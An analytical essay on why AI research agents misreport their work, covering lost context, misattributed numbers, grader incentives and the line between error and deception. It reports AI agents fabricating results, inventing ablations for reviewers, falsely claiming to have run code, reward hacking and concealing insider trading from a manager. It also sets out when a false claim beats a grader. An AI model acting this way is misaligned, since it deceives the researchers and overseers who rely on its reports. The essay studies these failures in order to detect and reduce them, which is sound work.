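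If lost context were a major cause, an agent's longer runs should contain more errors. At first sight they do. In *Into the Unknown*, submissions that passed the integrity check took a median of 2.3 hours and those that failed took 9.2. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested whether length itself was responsible by fitting this equation to all 135 submissions:

share of integrity criteria met = constant + β × log(hours) + agent effect + task effect

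The agent effect gives each agent its own average, and the task effect does the same for each research problem, so β measures whether a run does worse when it is long for that agent and that problem. Doubling the length of a run goes with a drop of about 3.6 percentage points without these two effects and about 0.4 points with them. The margin of error on the second figure is roughly 1.5 points either way, so there may be no effect at all. Most of the original pattern appears because the agents that run longest are also among the weakest.

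Lee and colleagues found the same when they compared runs by the same agent, and they found no association with the number of steps either. Steps are arguably the better test, because an agent can spend many hours waiting for a simulation without adding much to its context. These results do not support the idea that keeping runs short is enough to prevent misreports. But they do not rule out lost context as a cause, because nearly all of the runs were long, and perhaps most were long enough for the problem to arise.

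Delegation could have a similar effect. Suppose the classifier agent asks a subagent to run five seeds, one crashes, and the subagent replies, "The runs are finished; the mean is 71.4%." Unless the main agent opens the logs, it will write "five seeds", because nothing in its context shows that a run crashed. This is an inference from how such systems work, since no audit has traced a false method section to a subagent's message. Delegation does not necessarily increase errors. FARS, which divides its work among several agents, had by far the lowest rate of fabricated claims in the FabScore collection.

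### Numbers from the wrong place

A description can also be accurate while the number beside it belongs to something else. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand, which gives an idea of how often this happens. For each number, an annotator saw the passage in the paper and the three most similar entries in the agent's result files, and could open other files.

| Label | Numbers |
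|---|---|
| Traceable to the result the paper describes | 158 |
| Wrong source: the value occurs only for something else | 47 |
| Not found in the files | 6 |
| A setting or an extraction error, not a result | 45 |

Of the 211 actual results, 53 were unsupported, and 47 of those (89%) came from the wrong source. The sample deliberately included extra numbers that an automatic provenance checker had already certified. Weighting to correct for this lowers the wrong-source share to 81%.

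The mistakes follow a few patterns. One paper compared errors of "0.045 vs. 0.026", but the first figure was a standard deviation from a different experiment. Another reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for the new method, but the files recorded that score for the baseline. In others, the agent presented the result of a single seed as the mean of three, or an absolute error as a relative one. A few numbers matched entries in the files that were unrelated to the result, such as the 1.57 in the quantum-circuit paper, which matched a timing line.

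Errors like these are easy to make when a project has thousands of results with names like "rel_l2_mean" and "rel_l2_std". Alfaqeeh and colleagues think that agents lose track of where numbers come from while writing, so they recommend inserting values automatically. That is reasonable, but they labelled finished papers without watching the agents write them, so they could not tell whether an agent had retyped a number, misremembered it or chosen it because it looked better.

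The labels seem fairly reliable. Two annotators from the research team agreed on 94% of the 48 numbers they both labelled, though the first annotator had revised four labels after a check against the written rules. When that annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels, 75% of the new labels matched, and every change was towards "wrong source". Some of the 158 numbers counted as traceable may therefore not be.

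The split between 47 and 6 is harder to interpret. Result files contain so many numbers that almost any value will turn up somewhere. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues slightly shifted 1,351 reported numbers, so that each was certainly wrong, 88% of the shifted values still matched an entry in the files. If agents had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, and invented numbers matched as often as shifted ones, about 47 would have matched by chance, which is the number of matches the annotators found.

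The agents did not necessarily invent these values. A match with the baseline's score on the same measure is much better evidence of a mix-up than a match with a timer, and several of the recurring patterns are matches of the first kind. But the overall split cannot show that invention is rare, and the six missing values do not prove that it happened. The sample also comes from a single benchmark and a small number of papers, so the 81% could be quite different for other agents or other kinds of research.

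Automatic insertion can still put the wrong numbers in a paper. In the quantum-simulation run, the agent's own script put the simpler method's result where the new method's belonged, and a number inserted by a script looks more trustworthy than one typed by hand. Automatic insertion is reliable only if the script takes its values from the runs that the paper describes.

Agents can report accurately what they ran. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports on two papers that agents wrote about research questions from unpublished work. Before seeing the results, four of 11 people surveyed expected the agent to misreport or lie about whether an experiment had succeeded, and seven expected it to cherry-pick. The reviewers found no sign that it had hidden or misrepresented experiments or data to make its conclusions more compelling. The agent had written a single script that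 regenerated every result in the paper.

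## Why agents are pushed towards reporting success

The false statements in the classifier paper all make the work look better than it was. An uncorrected plan could explain them, but agents may also be pushed towards reporting success by their training, by reviewing software inside the research system, or by the task instructions.

### What training rewards

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader can be a person, a program that runs tests, or an LLM judge, which is a language model that scores work against written criteria.

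The argument that this encourages false reports has three premises:

1. A grader can read the report more easily than it can check the work.
2. A confident claim of success therefore earns more than an admitted failure whenever the grader does not notice that the claim is false.
3. Training strengthens whatever earns more.

If all three hold, false claims of success will become more common during training. This can happen without the model planning it, as long as the model makes a false claim in some of its attempts and scores well on them.

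Whether a false claim pays depends on how often the grader catches it. Suppose that an admitted failure earns r, an accepted claim of success earns 1, and a detected false claim loses c. If the grader detects a false claim with probability d, the claim earns on average:

(1 − d) × 1 − d × c = 1 − d(1 + c)

This is more than r when:

d < (1 − r) ÷ (1 + c)

Suppose the classifier agent had to run five seeds, and four of the runs crashed. An honest report gets a reward of 0.4. Falsely reporting a "mean of five seeds" gets 1 if the grader misses it and −0.5 if the grader catches it. The false claim has the higher expected reward if the grader catches fewer than 40% of such claims (0.6 ÷ 1.5). It averages 0.625 if the grader catches a quarter of them, and 0.25 if the grader catches half.

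| An admitted failure earns | A detected false claim loses | A false claim pays if the grader catches fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 0.4 | 3 | 15% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 13% |
| 0.8 | 3 | 5% |

In the first row, the grader rewards only success and never penalizes false claims, so an agent gains by making one whenever it has any chance of escaping detection. Doubling the credit for an admitted failure, from 0.4 to 0.8, discourages false claims about as much as raising the penalty for a detected one from 0.5 to 3.

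The first premise is weaker for programming than for research. A program can run an agent's code against a set of tests and ignore the closing message, in which case a false message earns nothing extra. No comparable test exists for whether a method section is accurate. At Agents4Science, AI reviewers raised concerns about 13.8% of the claims that FabScore classed as fabricated, which gives a rough idea of how often a reader would notice a false claim. At that detection rate and a penalty of 0.5, a false claim earns more on average than an admitted failure unless the admission earns at least 0.79. However, conference reviewers are not training graders, and a paper with many false claims gives a reviewer many chances to catch one.

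The third premise nearly describes how reinforcement learning works. It leaves open how far a habit spreads, because a model that learned to overclaim on programming tasks might not do so in a scientific paper. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document reporting the developer's tests of its new model, gives some evidence that training makes models think about their graders. OpenAI searched Astra's chain of thought, the text a model writes while reasoning, for passages about how its work would be graded or monitored. These passages became slightly more common during training, by an amount that varied between datasets, though a model that thinks about its grader does not necessarily mislead it.

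### A reviewer that asks for more

Pressure to report success can also arise after training, when one part of a research system criticises what another part has written. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka et al., 2025) describes a system that starts from one published paper and its code, looks for an improvement, runs experiments and ablations, and writes a paper. In each of three rounds, AI reviewers running on GPT-4o then comment on the draft and a writing agent revises it.

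When a reviewer commented that the ablation studies were not thorough enough, the writing agent often invented some, and the review score rose. The experiments were already over, so the agent could not run the missing studies. It could have admitted the gap or left the criticism unanswered. The reviewers saw only the paper, so their chance of detecting a plausible invention was close to zero. By the formula above, inventing the studies then gives the higher expected reward for any r below 1.

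In this case, the agent read a criticism and wrote text that answered it, and the score was not used to train the model. But a developer who trained a model on such scores would directly reward fabrication.

Miyai and colleagues told the writing agent not to invent data or results when a reviewer asked for an experiment that had not been run. They also gave it fuller results, in a structured summary of each setting and its outcome. The summary was particularly important, because with the ban alone the agent still tended to invent results when it lacked enough correct information. Even with both measures, at least two of the three papers they released described experiments that nobody had run. These tended to appear in ablations and analysis, where a reader is less likely to notice them than in the main results.

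The reason fuller results helped is unclear. The summary may have supplied information the agent lacked, or it may have let the agent satisfy the reviewer without inventing anything. The ban did neither, because the agent still faced the same criticism and still lacked the numbers. Miyai and colleagues report these findings as observations from building the system and give no rates for each condition, so the size of either effect is unknown.

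The papers' review scores also bear on the second premise. The system wrote 18 papers, six for each of three starting papers, and Miyai and colleagues picked the best of each six after reading the text, results and code. DeepReviewer, a model trained to review papers, gave one of their picks a 6. Others from the same six scored 6.25 and 6.50 but contained more false numbers and claims. This comparison covers only a handful of papers, but anyone choosing by review score would have picked a less accurate one.

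### Tasks that end only in success

In the same system, the task leaves no room for a negative result. The agent keeps modifying a method, for up to 50 trials, until the method beats the baseline, and only then moves on to the ablations. Miyai and colleagues tried about ten ideas for each starting paper to find one that worked. They cite a larger project, DeepScientist, in which 21 of about 5,000 ideas led to real innovations.

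When most ideas fail, the credit for admitting failure matters a lot. Suppose one idea in ten works and the rewards are the same as in the five-seed example. An agent that always reports honestly earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.46 per idea. An agent that always claims success earns about 0.66 if the grader catches a quarter of its false claims.

Repeated attempts to beat a baseline can also produce a false gain that the agent reports accurately. One of the starting papers was about detecting images that belong to none of a model's known categories. Evaluation code in this field conventionally processes familiar and unfamiliar images in separate batches. The agent often arrived at methods that normalised scores within each batch, so the adjustment depended on which kind of image the batch contained. This raised the score, but the method would lose that advantage if the two kinds of image were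 mixed together. Miyai and colleagues attribute the mistake to missing expertise, which is probably right, but a rule that stops the search at the first win also makes such a mistake more likely to reach a paper.

### The code that o3 did not run

Concern about false claims of completed work grew in April 2025, when the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. Transluce tested o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, without a tool for running code, yet the model often claimed to have run code to get its answer. In one conversation, it claimed to have used a laptop outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer. When users questioned such claims, o3 often defended them with more invented detail. Transluce also found that OpenAI's reasoning models falsely claimed to have used a code tool more often than its GPT models did.

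Transluce offered several hypotheses about the causes. Training that rewards only correct final answers does not reward a model for admitting that it cannot solve a problem, which is the incentive argument made earlier. A model trained with a code tool may also keep saying that it used the tool when the tool is unavailable. OpenAI's software removed the model's reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, so when a user asked how it had reached an answer, the model had no record of what it had done and may have made up a plausible account. Only the first hypothesis depends on false claims receiving more reward.

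OpenAI's own tests from the time loosely fit the first hypothesis. On questions about people, o3 made more claims overall than its predecessor o1, and therefore more correct claims and more false ones. This would be expected if training rewarded attempting an answer over admitting ignorance, but the two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to establish the cause.

Halstead and Westover found that a single comment in the prompt could affect such claims. They gave one of OpenAI's reasoning models code containing the number 6340427 and the comment "test with a prime number". The model almost always concluded that the number was prime, and it tended to claim falsely that it had searched exhaustively for factors. Without the comment, it still almost always reached this conclusion but made the false claim much less often. Perhaps the model was more likely to claim a check when the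 prompt already gave the answer.

### What developers measure in 2026

OpenAI's card for Astra includes two tests of how truthfully a model reports its work. The first uses coding tasks chosen to elicit false claims, such as that the model completed an action, verified a result or had access to a tool. GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as Astra on these tasks. In the second, the model needs a search tool that does not work, and it fails the test if its final message does not acknowledge the problem.

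| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Did not acknowledge the broken search tool | 77.8% | 1.6% |
| Falsified data labels in a simulated research task | 36 of 100 runs | 17 of 10,000 runs |
| Flagged for low-severity misbehaviour in simulated everyday coding | 19.5% of tasks | 13.6% of tasks |

By the rates in the first row, Sol failed about 49 times as often as Astra. OpenAI gave a ratio of ten for the search test when it released Astra, and the larger figure comes from a slightly revised version of the test that it ran later. When one rate is near zero, a small change in the test can change the ratio a lot, but Astra failed much less often than Sol in both versions.

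The test in the third row is closer to ordinary use. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the final turn, and had both models continue from there while another language model simulated the tools. A monitoring model then flagged misbehaviour. Low-severity flags were often for overstated confidence or success, but also covered other faults. Astra received 30% fewer of these flags, but it was still flagged on about one task in seven. The improvement was much smaller than on the tests designed to provoke false claims.

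Some of that 30% may not be a real improvement. The monitor relied on the chain of thought, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating information there. The LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next* questions whether some of Astra's better behaviour is good news or a warning sign.

OpenAI credits Astra's more honest reports to changes across its training, from the composition of its data to the grading during reinforcement learning. It also says that training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions. If better grading made the reports more honest, that would support the third premise, but OpenAI changed too much at once to tell whether it did.

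Anthropic has reported a similar drop. According to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the system card for Claude Fable 5, the model gave dishonest summaries of coding work in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Yet *Into the Unknown* found a mismatch between the paper and the code in all 15 of Fable 5's papers. The two results can both be right, because a summary of one coding task has far fewer places to go wrong than a paper about many hours of work, and the audit also counted honest mistakes. A low rate of dishonest summaries in a developer's test is therefore a poor guide to how accurately a model will describe a long study.

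Claude Opus 4.8 also had a mismatch in every paper. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, judged from Anthropic's card that the model's honesty as an agent had improved quite a bit, but that it had become somewhat worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in documents and web pages. His guess, as an outsider, was that Anthropic had removed some training against such attacks because it encouraged dishonesty. If he is right, training for one purpose can make a model's reports less honest even when nobody directly rewards false reports.

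### Changing the deadline and the instructions

If pressure causes false reports, changing the pressure should change how often they occur. When OpenAI tested Astra for "dots", its always-on agents, it gave the model a clock and simulated time budgets of different lengths, then repeated the test with the broken search tool. Astra failed to acknowledge the problem in 3.0% of cases when given four minutes, 3.3% when given either 30 minutes or four hours, and 2.5% when given a year. Misrepresentation in the coding tasks also stayed very low at every budget tested.

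A short deadline evidently did not make Astra less honest in these tests. The deadline may not have put it under much pressure, since four minutes could be plenty of time to report that a tool is broken. Because Astra already fails so rarely, its results are also weak evidence of how a deadline would affect a model like Sol, which failed most of the time without one.

Explaining the consequences of false data did reduce falsification. The falsified labels in the table come from a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, which Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave to Astra. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs and in none of 20,000 runs whose prompts explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. If the explanation had no effect, the chance of all 17 falling in the ordinary third of the runs would be (1/3)¹⁷, or about one in 129 million.

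Luck therefore does not plausibly explain the result, but the longer prompts may have worked by making the test more obvious. At one setting, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation in 41% of samples. Apollo does not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's alignment. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a person or withheld a correction.

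Forbidding bad behaviour has a more modest effect. *Section 4a*, part of an unofficial guide to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for coding problems that have no legitimate solution. Telling the model not to game the tests reduced how often it did so from 37.5% to 20.0% for Mythos Preview, and from 45.0% to 37.5% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. These figures measure reward hacking, which is raising a score in a way that defeats the purpose of the test. They do not measure false reports, but they resemble what Miyai and colleagues saw when they banned invention.

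Training may work better when combined with instructions. In a study of ways to make models more truthful, Anthropic got the best results from additional training on general examples that discourage deception and from prompts that encourage honesty.

A developer could test the training argument more directly by changing the reward. They could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, reward only one of them for admitting failure, and count the false reports each makes on new tasks.

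### Misreports that gain the agent nothing

Some of the false statements agents make bring no obvious benefit. The AI Scientist named the wrong graphics processors, Claude Opus 4.8 claimed to have used ten seeds for a grid method that needed only one run, and another agent's table understated its work by leaving out ten of its model's features. Agents may make such errors because they lose track of what they did, and their flattering errors may have the same cause.

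Incentives might explain false details about processors and seed counts, since naming a processor makes a method section look complete and reporting equal seed counts makes a comparison look tidy. Training could also create a general habit of filling gaps confidently, even where doing so brings no reward. But these explanations make the incentive argument hard to test, because almost any false detail can be called an attempt to look complete.

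The evidence that incentives contribute to false reports is strongest when an agent invents something that a reviewer has just asked for. It is weaker when a false description matches an old plan, because an agent that copies from an overambitious plan will overstate its work even if nothing rewards it for doing so. Missing information also seems to contribute independently of incentives, since fuller results helped the Jr. AI Scientist considerably and o3 had to account for reasoning it could no longer see. Knowing what an agent was rewarded for is not enough to determine whether any of these false statements is a lie.

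Misattributed numbers offer a cleaner test of whether agents favour their own methods. An agent that reads the wrong entry in a results file by accident should hurt its own method about as often as it helps it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found 47 misattributed numbers. If the errors were independent and each clearly helped or hurt the agent's case, chance alone would produce 31 or more helpful errors only about 2% of the time. A roughly even split would suggest that most of the errors were accidental.

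## Whether a false report is an error or a deception

The agent behind the classifier paper wrote "mean of five seeds", although it had run the winning variant only once. It may have believed the statement, written it without checking, or known it was false and wanted the reader to believe it. The paper and the result files could be identical in all three cases.

### Lying, deception, carelessness and honest error

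The most widely accepted definition of lying, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), has four conditions. The speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. Someone who sincerely repeats a falsehood has therefore not lied. The definition also does not require the statement to be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his captors that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing the comrade is somewhere else. The comrade turns out to be there, but the prisoner still lied.

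People can also deceive without lying. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend that week, and she answers that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she also went on a date with him the night before. An agent that compares the best run of a new classifier with the average of the old one can similarly mislead its readers using only true sentences.

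*Lying and Deception* notes that several philosophers no longer think a lie requires an intention to deceive. For an agent's report, though, that intention is the main difference between a deception and a mistake.

Researchers who study deception in AI usually count something as deception only if it serves a purpose. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. It contrasts this with a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be manipulating its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, it is more likely to be repeating a learned behaviour. An agent that writes "five seeds" because papers in its training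 data often did would resemble a dog that has just learned to whine.

Carelessness falls between deception and honest error. An agent is careless if it makes a statement without checking it, even though it had reason to check and could easily have done so.

| Kind | What the agent believed | Classifier example |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The statement was true, on reasonable evidence | A faulty log listed five finished runs |
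| Carelessness | The statement was true, or nothing definite | It copied "five seeds" from its plan without opening the log |
| Lie | The statement was false | It knew there was one run and wanted readers to think there were five |
| Deception without a lie | The statement was true but would mislead | It gave only the best score so that readers would take it for a typical one |

### Working out what an agent believed

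Whether a model believes its own report has to be inferred. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, infer this by comparing what a model states under pressure with what it answers without that pressure. They treat an answer as the model's belief if it gives that answer consistently to neutral questions. They define a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief, made with the intent that someone accept it as true.

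Each of their 1,500 examples includes a prompt that gives the model a reason to state a falsehood, such as a request to write publicity for a company with something to hide. They also ask the model about the same fact three times without that incentive, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief about the fact and do not count its statement as a lie. The ten models they list, all from early 2025 or before, lied in 27% to 63% of the examples. Newer models have replaced them all, but the method is still useful.

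An auditor could test whether a research agent knows that its report is false by copying the session just before the agent writes its paper and asking the copy how many seeds the winning variant was run with. If the copy answers "one" and the original then writes "five", the paper contradicts something the agent apparently knew.

That would still not show intent. Ren and colleagues built the intent to mislead into their scenarios and did not check for it in each answer. They did ask one model, GPT-4o, in a follow-up that removed the pressure, whether it had lied, and its replies matched their labels in 83.6% of cases. They counted only explicit falsehoods as lies, so the omission of 19 variants from the classifier paper would not count as one.

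Asking a question can also create the belief that the auditor is trying to measure. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, told two models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was the same in every run, so each model was in the same state every time and could not have made different choices. But when asked later what they had chosen, the models named options across the whole range. When the prompt assigned a secret choice, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. A copy of the classifier agent might likewise work out the number of seeds only when the auditor asks. Its answer would then show what the original could have known, but not what it had in mind while writing.

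Comparing a system's statements with its beliefs does not detect honest errors. *Truthful AI* (2021) points out that a deluded system could make many false statements that it believes, and a lie detector would not flag them.

### The argument for deception

The case that agents deceive their readers has four premises:

1. The execution record contained the correct information.
2. The agent had read it.
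3. The agent wrote something else in its report.
4. Its errors tend to favour success.

If all of these premises hold, the obvious conclusion is that the agent knew the truth and misreported it to make its work look better. Each premise is open to objection.

A record can contain the correct information but make it hard to find. For example, the classifier's configuration file still lists 400 epochs, and Claude Fable 5's completion checker failed to detect four missing runs. An agent that relies on such a record may have made an honest mistake in reading it or been careless in building it.

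An agent can also read something and fail to use it. Claude Opus 4.8 claimed ten runs of its grid method just after printing a count of one, though the false claim gained it almost nothing. Agents evidently misreport facts they have seen even when they have little motive to, which weakens any inference from the first three premises alone.

Chance can also produce a false statement. A language model scores the possible next words and usually picks at random among the more likely ones, so it can write a false answer even when it scored the true one higher. Shkolnikov gave two models short factual records and asked yes-or-no questions about them. The sampling settings, which limit the words a model can pick, often ruled out the false answer, but left it possible in 123 of 480 cases for one model and 31 of 480 for the other. In those cases, about one in five sampled answers was false.

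Repetition is weak evidence against a slip of this kind. In the guessing game, once a sampled choice was in the text, the model's later answers agreed with it about 99% of the time. An agent that writes "five seeds" in the abstract, the results and the conclusion may have made one mistake and then copied it.

Whether errors favour success is a question of fact that an auditor can test by counting.

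### The argument for error

The rival argument also starts from what auditors found:

1. Most unsupported numbers are real numbers in the wrong place.
2. Agents rarely fail the checks for overt cheating.
3. An agent that meant to deceive would invent results or cheat openly.

Most false reports would then be mistakes. Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who labelled 256 numbers by hand, make roughly this argument, though they leave the last premise unstated. Besides the low failure rate for hard-coded results, they report that agents failed 1% of the checks for using external code and almost none of the checks for presenting a replication as new work. They also compare agents to human researchers. A program that checked about 250,000 statistics in psychology papers found at least one inconsistency in about half the papers, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues regard such errors as mostly inadvertent.

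A number's location does not show how it got into the paper. The agent that credited its new method with the baseline's fidelity of 0.9992 could have read the wrong line or picked the better-looking one. Some of the other misplaced numbers may have been invented and match an entry only by chance.

The low rate of overt cheating is also less reassuring because the agents in *Into the Unknown* knew the integrity criteria and may have avoided what they expected the judge to look for. About one submission in six still used held-out data during development, which is a serious violation.

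The third premise is the weakest. An agent that expects someone to trace its numbers has a good reason to prefer a real number from the wrong experiment, because a simple search will find that number. This reasoning defends the case for deception, but if crude inventions and subtle mix-ups both count as signs of deception, no kind of error could count against it. Deciding between the two arguments requires a prediction on which they differ.

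### The direction test

If an agent's mistakes are neutral, they should hurt its results about as often as they help. Suppose an auditor finds 30 errors that clearly do one or the other, and 24 of them flatter the result. The chance of a split at least that uneven, in either direction, is:

2 × P(24 or more heads in 30 fair coin tosses) ≈ 0.0014

That is about one time in 700, so chance would be a poor explanation. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that a neutral mistake is equally likely to help or hurt, and either assumption could easily be wrong.

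Suppose the 30 errors come from ten tables, with three in each, and the agent filled each table from the wrong file. All three errors in a table then shift the result in the same direction. The auditor therefore has only ten independent observations, eight of which make the result look better. A split at least that uneven happens about 11% of the time by chance.

A neutral mistake may also favour the agent more than half the time, because when a new method performs badly, most of the other numbers in the results file are better than its own. Suppose the method's true score ranks eighth among ten entries and the agent copies one of the other nine at random. Seven of those nine are better, so 78% of such mistakes would make the method look better than it is. Out of 30 such mistakes, the auditor should expect about 23 to favour the method by chance.

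The auditor therefore has to know the correct value for each error and the values the agent could have picked by mistake. The search for errors also has to treat exaggeration and understatement alike, because a judge looking for exaggeration will find more of it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues did not report whether their 47 misattributed numbers tend to make results look better or worse, and their published examples are not enough to tell. For instance, reporting the baseline's 0.9992 as the new method's score flatters the new method only if it really scored lower.

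Even a real bias toward favorable errors does not prove intent to deceive. Suppose an agent makes 48 mistakes, of which 24 help its result and 24 hurt it. It rechecks only disappointing numbers, and so catches 18 of the harmful mistakes. The finished paper then has 24 mistakes that help and six that hurt. A split this uneven would arise by chance only about once in 700 times, yet the agent never wrote anything it believed to be false. Human researchers introduce the same bias when they look for bugs only after a bad result.

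The execution record can help narrow down the cause of a false report because it shows which results the agent rechecked. If the agent checked good and bad results equally often and most of its errors still make its results look better, selective checking cannot be the cause. The cause could still be deception or a trained habit of overclaiming.

Even if an agent's errors split about evenly between those that flatter the result and those that hurt it, some could still be deliberate. If five of 47 errors were deliberate exaggerations and the other 42 were equally likely to flatter or hurt the result, about 26 of the 47 would flatter it, which is indistinguishable from chance.

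### Agents whose own data contradict them

Some transcripts show that an agent knew the relevant facts. The InnovationEval agents, for example, knew they had selected runs, and some said so in their reports, which suggests they were not trying to hide it.

*Position* (Eulig, 2026) examines a different kind of false statement, in which an agent gets a usable result but explains it wrongly. The agents had to find out whether the arrival times of photons at a simulated light detector buried in ice could tell a passing muon from an electron. One measure that works is the share of photons arriving within about a nanosecond of the first one, which is about twice as large for muons at distances of 10 and 20 metres. The overall spread of arrival times works less well, because at 10 metres it is nearly the same for both particles.

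Eulig ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the task 20 times and two Gemini 2.5 models four times each. In four of the Claude runs and three of the Gemini runs, the agent's own data supported its result but not its explanation.

In one Claude run, the prompt contained a false claim that electrons would have the larger early share. The agent tested the claim and rejected it, as did the agents in the four other runs with that prompt. It then chose the overall spread as its main measure because, it said, a muon's light naturally spreads over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, but its own results gave 6.73 nanoseconds at 10 metres. The agent was willing to contradict its prompt based on evidence, but it did not scrutinise its own explanation in the same way.

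The other three Claude cases are closer to honest error. The agents defined "early" as the first 20–25% of each event's own time range. By that measure, the early fraction of light at 10 metres was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, and the agents concluded that electron light arrives in a sharper burst. But electron events contain about eight times as many photons, and a few late ones stretch the time range, so most of the light falls in the first quarter. With a fixed one-nanosecond window, the early fraction is 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons. The raw data therefore contradicted the agents' conclusion, but none of the three made this calculation or saw any other figure that contradicted it.

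One of Eulig's proposed checks turns an agent's explanation into a prediction and tests it at a distance that the agent did not use to support the explanation. The check flags four of the seven cases, though Eulig designed it after classifying them. It finds a wrong explanation whether or not the agent believed it.

Eulig classified all the runs alone and presents them as proof that the problem exists, not as an estimate of how common it is. The paper also states that the agents' explanations faithfully reflect their inferences, but it lists among its limitations that Eulig did not verify this. Carelessness still seems the most natural reading. *EurekaBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can discover scientific mechanisms, found similar habits. Its agents often relied on untested assumptions, left uncertainty unresolved and stopped without exploring further.

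### Models that misreport under pressure

The evidence for deception is stronger in a 2023 experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn. GPT-4 played a trader at a fictional firm that was under pressure to improve its results, and a colleague gave it an inside tip. The model sometimes traded on the tip and then gave its manager a different reason for the trade. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which is critical of research on AI scheming, quotes a passage in which the model reasons that it "can't admit to acting on insider information". The model had the truth in its context and gave a reason for not reporting it.

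The main objection is that the model was playing a part. Smith and colleagues argue that a model assigned the role of a trader may treat the exchange as fiction, with no real person to deceive. When they asked models whether prompts from MASK resembled real use, the larger and newer models generally answered that most kinds did not. Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them.

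Shkolnikov adds that the 2023 prompt supplied both the role and the objective. Shkolnikov also repeated the scenario with two small open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, in one version where the manager already knew about the tip and another where she did not. When she did not know, the preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen. An ordinary mistake should not depend on what the manager already knows, so this is good evidence that the chance to mislead her affected the answer.

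The size of the effect varied with the wording of the question, from 8 to 59 points for Gemma and from 1 to 25 for Qwen. Spelling out the cover story raised the preference for concealment by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, compared with supplying only a motive. These results come from one researcher's preprint, and neither model is among the leading ones.

Apollo's tests of GPT-6 Astra are closer to research work. In them, the model sometimes repeated a false claim when questioned, which is hard to explain as a slip, although Astra may have suspected it was being tested. A research agent may therefore misreport deliberately, but the audits of finished papers do not show that this causes most of the errors they find. Carelessness explains more of these errors, including those that don't benefit the agent.

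### What an agent's reasoning can prove

Suppose the classifier agent had written in its chain of thought, "Only one seed finished, but five will look better." Few people would want more evidence that it meant to deceive. Smith and colleagues agree that deception is generally clear when a model spells out its intent like this.

The absence of such a passage proves much less. Models do not always write down what influences their answers, and Smith and colleagues expect that future models may deceive without putting it into words.

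Explanations that an agent gives afterwards are even weaker evidence. When Shkolnikov asked models to explain their choice in the guessing game, they justified whichever option had been sampled, although they did give the real reason if the prompt had supplied one in advance. If an agent says it wrote "five seeds" because it misread its plan, that could be true, or the model may have made up a plausible explanation when asked. Reasoning written before the false statement is better evidence because it could have influenced what the agent wrote.

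### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Researchers can learn more by changing the agent's situation than by asking it about its motives. They could give it the same task many times and vary one thing.

| What the researchers change | If the cause is honest error | If the cause is carelessness | If the cause is deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent that readers will have the logs | Little change | Fewer false statements, because it checks more | Fewer false statements, even without more checking |
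| Show it the correct number of runs just before it writes | The error mostly disappears | The error mostly disappears | The error often remains |
| Reward it for showing that the new method fails | Errors do not follow the reward | Errors follow the reward if it rechecks only unwelcome results | Errors follow the reward |

The first experiment requires the execution record as well as the finished papers. If an agent opens its logs more often when it expects readers to see them, it has become more careful. If it checks its logs no more often than before but stops making false claims, it probably already knew which claims were false.

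Real results may not fit the table neatly. In the trading scenario, Shkolnikov's instruction to maximise returns made the models more inclined to conceal the tip. If they were pursuing returns, the effect should have reversed when concealment meant losing the gains, but it only shrank, from 12 points to 3 for Gemma and from 9 to 4 for Qwen. The instruction may have led the models to act like a ruthless character more than to pursue returns. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory, partly because the models did not represent the payoffs reliably.

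### When intent matters

Someone deciding whether to adopt the new classifier does not need to know why the agent wrote "five seeds". The evidence for the gain is equally weak whatever the reason, and the remedy is to run more seeds.

Intent matters more to a developer choosing how to fix the agent. Keeping better records and automatically inserting results into the paper should help an agent that loses track of its runs. These fixes would help less with an agent that wants to mislead, because it could label the wrong run as the right one. Having a second copy of the model check the paper would also probably work better against carelessness than against deception, since the copy may share the original's motives.

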